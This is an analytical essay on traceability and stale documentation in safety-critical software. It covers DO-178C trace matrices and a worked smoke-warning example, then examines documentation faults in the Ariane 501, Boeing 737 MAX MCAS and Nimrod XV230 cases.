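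Adding a link to a traceability matrix can raise coverage but never lower it, even if the link is wrong. A matrix with a mark in every cell has 100% coverage and is useless. Nobody would submit that, but a team can get some of the same effect by linking each requirement to a whole test suite or a module of 5,000 lines.

### Which objectives it serves

Five of DO-178C's objectives depend directly on trace links.

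| What the project has to show | Software levels |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements are traceable to system requirements | A to D |
| Low-level requirements are traceable to high-level requirements | A to C |
| Source code is traceable to low-level requirements | A to C |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | A to D |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | A to C |

DO-178C has separate objectives requiring that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones and that the source code comply with the low-level ones. The standard doesn't accept a link as proof of compliance, so someone has to read both items. For test coverage, the project must show that each requirement has test cases and that those cases include the normal and abnormal inputs the standard asks for. The matrix can show only that the test cases exist, so a coverage percentage alone doesn't meet the standard's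 requirements.

An empty cell can be correct, because derived requirements have no upward link and go to the safety assessment instead. A hurried engineer can clear the tool's warning by linking a derived requirement to a vaguely related system requirement, but this also removes the derived requirement from the list that the safety engineers will see.

### Four requirements and four tests

The cargo-smoke warning can serve as a small worked example. Suppose the software has four high-level requirements, each with one function and one test.

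| Requirement | Function | Linked test | What the test does |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Raise the warning when two of the three sensors have read above the threshold for five seconds | C1 | T1 | Holds two sensors above the threshold and checks after six seconds that the warning is on |
| R2: Keep the warning on until the crew press reset | C2 | T2 | Raises the warning, removes the smoke, checks that the warning stays on, then presses reset |
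| R3: Ignore any sensor whose reading is outside its valid range | C3 | T3 | Supplies three low, valid readings and checks that the warning stays off |
| R4: Record the time of each warning | C4 | T4 | Raises the warning and checks the time in the log |

Here V = {(R1, T1), (R2, T2), (R3, T3), (R4, T4)}. Every requirement has a test and a function, every function and test has a requirement, and coverage is 4/4, or 100%. All four tests pass.

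T3 does not test R3, because it never supplies a reading outside the valid range. If the programmer forgot the range check, a sensor with a damaged wire could read far too high and be counted as detecting smoke, and T3 would still pass. Coverage analysis can expose the bad link if C3 contains a range check, because it will show that no test made C3 reject a reading, and an engineer will ask why. If the check is missing, the tests may well execute every line of C3, and the analysis will then show no gap.

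The specification also needs a fifth requirement, for the case where two of the three sensors fail. The software then ignores both, as R3 requires, and the remaining sensor can't satisfy the two-sensor rule in R1. A fire in the hold will raise no warning, and the crew will not have been told that the system is out of action. No computation on R, C and T can find this gap, because R contains only the requirements that somebody wrote. Checking the links from the system requirements to the software requirements doesn't find it either, because the system requirement for a smoke warning is already linked to R1. A safety engineer who asked what happens when sensors fail would probably find it in a few minutes.

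| Fault | What software can find from the matrix | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement has no test | The fault itself | Writing a suitable test |
| A function has no requirement | The fault itself | Deciding whether to delete it or add a requirement |
| A link leads to a deleted test | The fault itself, if the tool checks that the test exists | Finding out what replaced the test |
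| One end of a link has changed | That a change happened, if the tool keeps versions | Deciding whether the link still holds |
| A test does not exercise its requirement (R3 and T3) | Nothing | Comparing the requirement with the test's steps |
| A requirement has one test and needs several | Nothing, unless the plan sets a number | Working out which cases matter |
| A needed requirement is missing | Nothing | Knowing how the aircraft should behave |

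Whether a check can be computed from the matrix or requires reading the documents matters more than whether a machine or a person does it. Language models can now do some of the work of comparing requirements with tests, but they need the text of both, which the matrix doesn't contain. To find a missing requirement, they also need information about the aircraft.

By the mid-1990s, Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein had used focus groups and a survey to study why traceability fails (summarised in Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz, *Why don't we trace?*, 2023). They distinguished tracing a requirement forwards, into design, code and tests, from tracing it back past the specification to the people and documents it came from. They attributed poor practice partly to limited tools and partly to weak collaboration between the people who provide trace information and those who use it. Practitioners often could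 not find or reach the sources of a requirement. This problem was worse when users were spread over several teams and less common in small teams with clear responsibilities.

A certification matrix traces software requirements back to system requirements, which are also written documents. It seldom identifies the engineer who chose the five-second value, or anyone who could explain why the specification doesn't cover two failed sensors.

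### How links decay

A link records a judgement about two items as they were on a particular day, so it can become wrong when somebody edits either of them. In the smoke example, suppose the safety engineers change R1 from five seconds to three. The programmer isn't told, so the code still waits for five. T1 still passes because it checks for the warning after six seconds. The matrix still pairs R1 with C1 and T1 and shows 100% coverage, although the code no longer meets the requirement.

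Changes to the code or tests can also make links wrong. A programmer splits C2 in two and moves the reset logic into the new function, but the link still points to the old one. A tester shortens T2 to save time and drops the step that removes the smoke. According to *ReqToCode* (2026), the general weakness is that the usual requirements tools store links as internal data that plays no part in programmers' daily work. A developer can delete a function that implements a requirement and get no warning from the traceability system.

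Even a low rate of change can make many links in a traceability matrix wrong within a few years. If each end of a link has a 1% chance per month of changing in a way that makes the link wrong, and nobody repairs it, the chance that the link is still correct is 79% after one year (0.99²⁴) and 62% after two. The 1% is invented, and real rates must vary a great deal between projects. Some tools mark a link as suspect when either end changes, which helps if someone then checks it. But a busy engineer with 300 suspect links can clear them all at once without checking, and the matrix will look the same as if each link had been checked carefully.

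### Why people fill in the matrix late

Rempel writes that projects rarely plan their tracing, and that it is often "implemented as an afterthought". One reason is that a link made early needs checking every time either end changes. If only an assessor will ever use the link, it takes the least work to make it shortly before the assessment.

Other research that Ruiz and colleagues review fits this explanation. Ramesh studied the adoption of traceability in the late 1990s and found two groups of users. One group traced because a customer or standard demanded it, used simple methods, and had managers who called it a necessary evil. The other group used the links in its own development work, and its managers supported tracing even where nobody required it. Arkley and Riddle surveyed nine software projects in 2005 and blamed poor practice on a lack of direct benefit to the people doing the work.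 A link mostly saves time for someone other than the programmer who enters it, perhaps years later.

Ruiz and colleagues' own survey is more favourable to tracing. They collected questionnaires from 55 practitioners in 13 countries and interviewed 14, eight of whom had also answered the questionnaire. Respondents saw cost as an obstacle to better practice but believed the benefits were larger. They did most of their tracing by hand. The researchers recruited participants mainly through LinkedIn, Reddit and e-mail, and people who volunteer for a survey about traceability probably care about it more than most. The survey also collected opinions about value and did not measure what the links saved.

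DO-178C's development review limits how late a project can link its requirements to code, because the reviewer follows system requirements down to the code when about three-quarters of the material exists. The links to tests can wait longer. Late linking still has some value, since an engineer who goes through the requirements one by one before an audit may find one without a test and write a good test for it.

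Early in a project, an engineer naturally asks which tests a requirement needs. A week before an audit, with 40 empty cells and a finished test suite, the engineer is tempted to ask which existing test could go in each cell. T3 in the smoke example is the sort of test that would end up against R3, since it involves sensor readings and it passes. Any tool can find an empty cell, but once someone fills it with a plausible wrong link, only a careful reader can find the fault. Pressure to reach 100% can therefore make a project's faults harder to see without fixing any of them.

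### Faults in the trace data of real projects

*Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of trace data submitted to a regulator. It examined the traceability information in ten submissions that manufacturers prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, and identified nine widespread problems that made it harder for the agency to judge the products' safety in good time.

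According to Rempel, all ten manufacturers had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Individual links and whole paths between kinds of item were missing, and other links were redundant. Some links were at the wrong level of detail, so a reader could not work out why they existed. Ten submissions are too few to estimate how common such faults are among medical devices. But the companies had prepared these documents for a regulator and had presumably tidied them up first.

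Rempel, Mäder and two colleagues followed this in 2014 with a study of seven safety-critical systems. They modelled the items and links that each relevant guideline prescribes, then used software to compare the project's data with the model. None fully conformed. *Software and systems traceability for safety-critical projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), the report of a research seminar, notes that the problems were similar to those in the FDA submissions.

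None of the projects fully conformed, but one missing link among thousands is enough to fail that test, and departing from a guideline is not in itself dangerous. However, a comparison of this kind finds mostly structural faults, such as missing paths and redundant links. A link like the one between R3 and T3 would have passed. The projects may therefore have had fewer or more important problems than the headline result suggests, and people would have to read the links to find out.

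Outside regulated industries, the links may not exist at all. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes a project in which researchers at Sweden's Blekinge Institute of Technology set out to help a large telecommunications company with its software quality problems. They found that the basic links between requirements and test cases were missing, so they could not apply the solution they had in mind. Tools could not make up for this, because what a tool contains depends on how rigorously people use it.

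*TVR* (2025) describes a language-model system that checks links between automotive requirements and finds links that engineers left out. Three filters reduced the pairs of requirements that might be missing a link to 30,598, then 14,494 and finally 1,919. The model classified 502 of these as missing a link. People checked all 502 by hand, with very high agreement between them, and confirmed 85.5%.

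So about 429 real links were missing from the project's data. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers checked only the pairs the model picked out. Some of the model's mistakes came from messages that were an input in one requirement and a trigger condition in another. The shared wording makes the two requirements look linked when they aren't, and an engineer in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

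There is little data of this sort. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on links between software documents, reports that researchers applied 95% of the linking methods in academic settings and only 5% in specific industrial projects. It also advises practitioners to periodically review their existing links and remove those of low value. That is sensible for links a team keeps for its own use, but a DO-178C project can't drop links that an objective requires, even if its engineers rarely use them.

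### Whether links lead to fewer defects

The strongest evidence in favour of traceability is an experiment on maintenance. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing programs, a project planner and a medical records system. Each program's developers had already made these changes, so the participants' answers could be compared with theirs. Half the tasks came with trace links. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, which limited the effect of differences in programming skill. They solved 461 tasks in all, according to itemis, a company that sells traceability software.

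On average, people with traceability links worked 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions. Someone changing an unfamiliar program must first find the relevant parts, and a link from the requirement leads straight to them. Without one, people are more likely to miss a place that also needs changing.

The experiment measured the benefit of using links but not the effort of making them. Participants were new to the code, and presumably gained more from directions than someone who has worked on it for five years would. Avionics software often stays in service for decades, though, so newcomers will maintain much of it. The experiment also compared having links only with having none. A maintainer with a badly outdated matrix might do worse than one with no matrix, because a wrong link gives a reason to stop looking.

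Rempel and Mäder looked for an effect of traceability on defects in a 2017 study of 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. They chose four activities that use trace links while a team implements requirements, and measured how completely each project's existing links would support each activity. They related these measures to the projects' defect rates with a Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts. For three of the four activities, more complete links went with fewer defects, and Rempel and Mäder concluded that complete traceability lowers the defect rate.

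The data don't establish that traceability links reduce defects. Teams that record their links thoroughly are probably also more careful about reviews and tests, and those habits could account for the lower defect rate even if nobody used the links. A regression can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured, and carefulness is hard to measure. Defects may also cause missing links, because people working on a project full of bugs rush out repairs without recording what each one is for.

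Open-source teams usually record links and defects in an issue tracker, so a team that is diligent about links probably reports more of its defects too. This bias would make well-linked projects look worse than they are, but they still did better. The experiment also makes a causal effect more plausible, since people who had links got more of their changes right. It seems reasonable to believe that links prevent some defects when developers use them. These two studies don't show how many, or how much of the difference between the 24 projects is due to the teams.

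The result is even harder to apply to certified software. Open-source developers choose how many links to record, so completeness varies between projects and researchers can compare it with defect counts. A DO-178C project has to account for every requirement before approval, so its coverage will be close to 100% whether its engineers recorded the links as they worked or in the last fortnight. Certified projects can still differ in how many of their links are correct, but neither the experiment nor the open-source study measured that.

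## Why specifications go stale

The text at either end of a trace link can become wrong even when the link is sound. A specification is stale when it was once right, or was meant to be, but no longer describes the product or how people use it. Even careful teams end up with stale specifications, for several reasons.

### How a correct document becomes wrong

People notice a wrong program much sooner than a wrong document. If a programmer breaks the cargo-smoke software, it fails to compile, a test fails, or a crew gets a false warning. But if the programmer correctly shortens the wait from five seconds to three and the design document still gives five, nothing fails. The error stays until somebody compares the document with the code, and the people who read design documents most closely tend to be newcomers, who have little reason to doubt them.

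The programmer may also not be allowed to correct the document. On an aircraft project, the programmer may work for a supplier, while the manufacturer owns the system requirements and a separate group owns the safety analysis. The programmer can change the code in an afternoon but must ask the manufacturer and the safety group to update their documents, and both have their own deadlines.

Companies require approval for changes to safety documents to prevent careless edits, but this also discourages corrections. Changing "five" to "three" takes a minute, but in a signed document it may also need a change request, two reviewers and a new issue number, perhaps six hours of staff time in total. A sensible engineer therefore saves the correction for the next planned issue, and until then other readers don't know that the sentence is wrong.

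A document can go stale even when nobody changes the product. Requirements depend on assumptions about the setting, such as how quickly smoke spreads through the hold. If an airline fits the same detector in a much larger hold, the document still describes the software accurately, but the five-second wait may no longer suit the aircraft.

An analysis goes stale when somebody changes a number it depends on without updating the analysis. Suppose safety engineers have shown that the crew will get a smoke warning within the required 60 seconds. Smoke takes 40 seconds to reach the sensors, the software waits 5 seconds, and the display takes up to 10 more, for a maximum of 55 seconds. After complaints about false alarms, the team raises the software's wait to 12 seconds and updates the requirement, the code and the test to match. The warning can now take 62 seconds, but the safety analysis still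 shows the system meeting the limit.

### The arithmetic of forty changes

Suppose a passage in a specification starts out right, the product then changes 40 times in ways that affect it, and engineers update the text for 98% of such changes. The passage is still right only if they updated it all 40 times. The chance of that is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

| Share of changes carried into the text | Chance the passage is right after 10 changes | After 40 changes | After 100 changes |
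|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |

The calculation assumes that every change affects the passage, that each has the same chance of being missed regardless of the others, and that nobody later corrects a miss. The 98% is invented. Many passages in a certified product will need updating only two or three times, not 40.

The last assumption matters most. If each further change to the product brings a 10% chance that somebody corrects an already wrong passage, the share of correct passages levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%.

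Carelessness is also unlikely to be spread evenly. If four passages in five have owners who never miss a change, and the owners of the fifth miss 10% of changes, the average is still 98%. But about 80% of passages are right after 40 changes, because all the errors are in the neglected fifth. A team with this pattern would gain more by finding the neglected passages than by asking everyone to be a little more careful. It can't tell from the average alone whether its errors are concentrated this way.

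### What engineers report and what researchers have counted

*How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (Lethbridge, Singer and Forward, 2003) combines three studies: interviews with engineers at 13 sites, observation of maintainers at a large telecommunications company, and a survey of 48 people specifically about documentation. Of the 45 people who answered the question, 68% agreed at least somewhat that documentation is always outdated relative to the system. For documents that engineers update at all, respondents mostly said the update comes several weeks after the software changes. Only 25 people answered that question, so the result is a rough indication at best.

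Engineers did keep test cases and test plans fairly current. Lethbridge and colleagues explain this by effort and reward. A test case has a simple structure and an obvious use, since an outdated one fails when somebody runs it. Specifications are long and varied, and an engineer who corrects one seldom sees any benefit. The researchers argue that engineers judge, consciously or not, which documents are worth updating, and they reject the idea that engineers are lazy.

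According to the interviews, engineers did update documents continually when the update was part of completing a change request. Certified projects normally organise their changes this way, so their documents may well be more current than the survey suggests. The published results don't separate certified software from other software.

More recent work counts changes in project histories instead of asking people. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) that AI coding agents wrote between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code but no documentation file. The figure was 55% for new features and 78% for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does).

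That figure is a count of missing updates, many of which may have been unnecessary. Refactoring often leaves nothing to correct in the documents, which could explain why its figure is high. The method also misses both comments inside code files and documents that a project keeps elsewhere, and it counts an irrelevant changelog edit as documentation. There is no comparable figure for human programmers, so the study can't show that agents are worse. Two-thirds of the requests came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, and today's agents are much more capable.

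De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also followed individual files over time. When an agent had changed a code file without updating any documentation, a later change to that file came with a documentation update within 90 days in 24% of cases. The figure was 48% when the earlier change had included a documentation update. Part of the gap reflects differences between projects. Within the same project, documenting a file raised the chance of later documentation by about 19 percentage points, with a margin of error from 3 to 35 points. This fits better with missed updates being concentrated in neglected passages than with their being spread evenly.

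Files changed without documentation were also slightly more likely to need a bug fix within 90 days (16.6% against 14.9%). For whole pull requests, the documented ones were more likely to need a fix, because they were nearly four times as large and had more places for a bug to appear. The file-level comparison does not adjust for task type or project, so hurried or difficult changes could explain both the missing documents and the bugs.

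Measuring true mismatch requires comparing what a text means with what the code does. *DocSync* (2026), which describes an AI agent for repairing documentation, singles out changes in which a function keeps its signature (its name, inputs and outputs) but behaves differently. A tool that checks only whether the names in a document still exist will miss these changes, such as shortening the smoke detector's wait from five seconds to three.

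### Ariane 501: old software on a new flight path

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the system from Ariane 4 with its software almost unchanged.

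One part of that software aligned the unit with gravity and true north before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because of a requirement more than ten years old. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, this let the launch team restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they had not wanted to change something that worked.

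Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as its predecessor. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment software tried to convert a value related to that speed into an integer format too small to hold it. This caused an error, and the specification required the computer to shut down after any error. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down a twentieth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data. The main computer interpreted this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

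The engineers had considered such errors and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left three unprotected because the computer's workload was limited and they believed those values could not grow too large. The horizontal value never did on Ariane 4's flight path. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check the engineers' reasoning. The project's partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the unit's requirements.

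The supplier tested the unit thoroughly, but against a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 flight path. The board concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault on the ground. Simulations of the whole rocket did use the new flight path, but the engineers had replaced the real unit with software that imitated it.

The board praised the programme for the "completeness and traceability of documents". But the source code did not give the reason for leaving three variables unprotected, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find it among so many documents. The board recommended that reviewers consider the substance of arguments instead of checking that verifications had been done. It also wanted engineers to give justifications as much attention as code and keep the two consistent.

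Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputed the board's diagnosis of software specification and design errors. He blamed a failure to capture the requirements of Ariane 5 and its environment, and faults in the design of the on-board computing system. The choice between these diagnoses affects which engineers should change their methods. On either account, software engineers who checked the code against its written requirements would have found that it met them.

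### The 737 MAX: a function that outgrew its documents

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control computer. It pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly, and let it move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots later found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

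In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both accidents, false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Two official accounts cover the documents in most detail. A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee wrote the *Final Committee Report* (September 2020), which Republican members did not endorse. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, the senior Republican said the investigation had started from its conclusion and worked backwards. The facts about the documents come largely from Boeing's own records and the technical review.

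| Document | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Boeing's internal sheet of MCAS requirements | Boeing issued a revision with the 2.5-degree limit on 30 March 2016, the day managers approved the change |
| Certification plans | Boeing did not update them to describe the low-speed function |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | Boeing did not update it to describe the low-speed function |
| Final safety assessments for the stabiliser and the autoflight system | Boeing sent the FAA new revisions in November 2016 and January 2017, but the technical review found that it had not updated the safety assessments consistently |
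| Flight crew manual | Boeing removed the references to MCAS, with the FAA's permission |

So the engineers who designed MCAS had an up-to-date specification, but the documents describing the function to the FAA were stale. Committee staff asked Michael Teal, the programme's former chief engineer, who would have been responsible for informing the FAA. He replied that somebody would have had to update the certification plans.

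Boeing also revised its hazard assessment in 2016. The new version still depended on how quickly pilots reacted, and treated a reaction slower than 10 seconds as much more serious, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. But The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the safety assessment Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about pilots' reactions.

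Some people at the FAA knew about the larger function, although Boeing had sent no documents detailing it. The agency's test pilots flew with it in the summer of 2016, and Boeing maintains that it told regulators about the wider speed range on numerous occasions. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) quotes the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who found that flight-test staff were aware of the change but "key FAA certification engineers" and the people who approved pilot training were not.

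The manual shows how easily two groups can end up working from different versions. Managers approved the MCAS redesign at a meeting on the morning of 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that day, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 e-mailed an FAA official to ask whether the company could leave MCAS out of the manual and training material. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

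The form of the documents made the problem worse. Because the MAX was a modified 737, many of its certification documents were revisions of those for the previous model, and the technical review found the description of MCAS scattered among several of them. The reviewers advised the FAA not to accept descriptions split up this way. They had not seen what Boeing presented in its briefings, so they could not judge how much the FAA had learned that way.

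Cost also discouraged Boeing's staff from drawing attention to MCAS. According to a record of a 2013 meeting, "every new buzzword" costs the company and airlines money through changed manuals and training. The staff decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and one of the FAA's designees at Boeing agreed. Boeing later emphasised the first part of this decision, that the team had kept the name.

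After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review of its own oversight. According to the committee, the draft acknowledged gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but identified no "noncompliances". If that is right, Boeing could leave its certification plans out of date on a function this important without breaking any rule, in the FAA's view.

### A stale text or a wrong decision

It is tempting to blame both disasters on outdated documents, but keeping every sentence current would have removed only some of the causes.

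| What went wrong | Kind of fault | What a current document could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 kept running its alignment software after lift-off | Stale requirement | Someone might have removed the function, and the rocket would have survived the error |
| The partners left the flight path out of the unit's requirements | Decision | Nothing, because the document matched what they had agreed |
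| The computer shut down after any error | Decision | Nothing, because the specification was accurate |
| Boeing's certification plans omitted low-speed MCAS | Stale text | More FAA engineers would have known about the larger function |
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | Decision | Nothing directly, though a better-informed reader might have objected |
| Boeing relied on pilots reacting in about 4 seconds | Doubtful assumption | Little, unless Boeing had also disclosed its contrary test result |

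The last of these shows how changing one number can make an aircraft's safety depend much more on an old assumption, in this case that the pilot would react in 4 seconds. The technical review gives MCAS a speed of 0.27 degrees per second. At that speed, a single false activation under the old limit ended after about 2 seconds, before the pilot was assumed to react. Under the new limit, it could continue for 9 seconds. A pilot who reacted in 4 seconds would stop it at about 1.1 degrees, but one who took 10 seconds would get the full 2.5 degrees.

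But Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption well before it enlarged MCAS. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this finding in the internal requirements sheet and repeated it through six updates between 2015 and 2018. The sheet was current, but the people who could have acted on the finding either didn't see it or accepted the risk. Boeing never gave the finding to the FAA.

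An up-to-date certification plan might still have led someone to question the design. Members of the technical review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer MCAS, and that a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser would probably have revealed that it could overpower the pilots' controls. The reviewers were certification specialists making an informed judgement, but they already knew from two accidents where to look. An FAA engineer in 2016 would have had to spot the problem among many other changes.

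### Change impact analysis

DO-178C's main defence against stale data is change impact analysis. Before modifying approved software, engineers work out what else the modification could affect. They follow trace links from the changed item to its requirements, design, code and tests. They also look for connections that the links don't record, such as another function that reads the same data or must finish before a deadline. The system safety team considers whether the change creates a new hazard or requires a higher software level. Engineers then update the affected documents and repeat the affected reviews and tests.

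In the smoke example, a good analysis would connect the new 12-second wait to the one-minute limit, and somebody would redo the sum. Moving software to another aircraft also counts as a change under DO-178C, even if the code stays the same, and the safety assessment has to cover the new installation. Ariane 5 was not a DO-178 project, but its engineers faced this kind of change.

The method saves a great deal of work because after each edit, engineers verify only what they judge to be affected, not the whole program. If they use outdated trace links, or a design document that omits a connection, they may misjudge what is affected and miss other data that needs updating.

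Assumptions that nobody wrote down can't appear in the analysis. The specification of Ariane's inertial unit did not mention the limits that its software imposed on the flight path, so engineers could compare the new rocket with the old specification line by line and find no conflict. The inquiry board wanted to make a statement of such limits mandatory for every mission-critical device, which might have helped here more than any amount of careful tracing.

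Another weakness is that small changes add up. Suppose a calculation must finish within 20 milliseconds and takes 18, and each of six modifications adds 0.4 milliseconds. An engineer who compares each version only with the previous one finds a slowdown of about 2% each time and calls it negligible, but the sixth modification brings the total to 20.4 milliseconds, which is over the limit. Comparing each version with the original limit would catch this. That is easy for a single number but much harder for something like a pilot's workload.

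The technical review found this problem at the level of the whole aircraft. The Changed Product Rule, which governs approval of modified aircraft in the United States, requires a manufacturer to reassess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect, but not the rest. Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. The reviewers considered it effective for separate changes but inadequate for their cumulative effects and for the way systems and people interact. They recommended that manufacturers evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its crew, and match the depth of the analysis to the effect of the change. This would catch more problems but take more work, and someone would still have to estimate a change's effect before deciding how deeply to analyze it.

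The authority often depends on the manufacturer to estimate how significant a change is, and an impact analysis that starts by classing a change as minor will probably end early. The inspector general found that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models, and that it did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant. At a familiarisation meeting in May 2012, the 482 slides included two lines about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2020).

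After the accidents, Boeing and the FAA reviewed the documents again. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), a meeting in September 2019 led Boeing to explain in writing how its hazard assessments for the aircraft and for its separate systems fitted together. In December 2019, Pasztor (2019), who administered Boeing's delegated certification work, resubmitted the flight control computer's Plan for Software Aspects of Certification at revision C. This plan opens the software certification process, but Boeing was revising it for aircraft that had been in service for more than two years.

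### What an outdated document is still good for

In the survey by Lethbridge and colleagues, 81% of engineers agreed at least somewhat that documentation can be useful even when it is not fully up to date. Fewer said it was always outdated. Engineers valued documents most for learning a system: 61% rated them effective for this, compared with 32% for finding detailed information. An architecture description can give a newcomer the right general idea long after the system's details have changed.

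Survey respondents also rated how accurate each type of document was and how often they consulted it. The two ratings were fairly strongly correlated for low-level designs (0.58) but not for specifications (0.03), so engineers seemed to consult specifications about as often whether or not they trusted the details. These are opinions, and behaviour may differ, since people may seldom open a document they value highly. When the researchers watched engineers at the telecommunications company, documentation accounted for only 12 of 357 recorded events.

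This is a good argument against forcing engineers to keep every page current. They could spend the time testing instead of correcting details that nobody uses, and deleting an old design description because three of its numbers are wrong would usually be a mistake. The argument is weaker for safety analyses, where a single wrong number can overturn the conclusion. A smoke analysis, for example, can give the wrong answer even if two of its three figures are correct.

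The harm a stale specification does also depends on who reads it. A maintainer who doubts a sentence can check it against the code, and experienced maintainers soon learn which documents to distrust. An FAA engineer reading the MCAS certification plan had no such habit, and nothing in the plan showed that the function had become four times as powerful.

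## Documents that nobody reads

People at the FAA did read Boeing's out-of-date certification plans. Some other safety documents go only to an assessor, who checks just that they exist and carry the right signatures, so nobody is likely to notice if one of them is wrong.

A series of sensible decisions can produce documents that nobody reads. Suppose a new regulation requires a hazard analysis for a product already in use. The people who operate and repair the product are busy, so a manager hires a contractor, who writes several volumes from drawings and old reports. The manager needs the volumes to exist but doesn't need to know what is in them. The operators never asked for them and carry on as before.

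As with a stale specification, nothing fails when one of these volumes is wrong. If a hazard analysis wrongly describes a pipe as cold during flight, the error can stay uncorrected for the life of the aircraft because nobody uses that description.

Extra signatures may not help if each signatory relies on the others to read the document. Suppose three organisations sign a report that contains an error, and anyone who reads it properly has a 60% chance of spotting the error. If all three read it independently, the error survives only 6% of the time (0.4³). If each reads it only one time in five, the error survives 68% of the time (0.88³). A single reviewer who always read the report would miss the error 40% of the time.

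### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Three organisations were involved in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The Nimrod's covered the whole aircraft and had little to do with software, but investigators studied in unusual detail how it was written and approved.

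On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) presents the results of an independent inquiry that the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led for the government. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his executive summary. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay, and caught fire on the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, and BAE Systems, which made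 the aircraft, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. But British and American agencies had confirmed the main conclusions of an earlier RAF inquiry, which also blamed escaped fuel and the duct.

Engineers had created the danger over about 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, added an air-conditioning pack supplied by the duct in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that Britain set up after the accident, notes that quite possibly nothing on XV230 failed. The fuel probably came out of a valve and met the duct while both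 were working as designed. A mechanic looking for broken parts would not have found this problem. Someone had to consider the design as a whole, which was the purpose of the safety case.

### Who wrote, checked and accepted the safety case

Work on the safety case began in April 2001, more than 30 years after XV230 entered service. It ended in March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) team that managed the Nimrod carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

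Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was still open and unclassified when the company handed over its work. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work in its reports. At the handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved.

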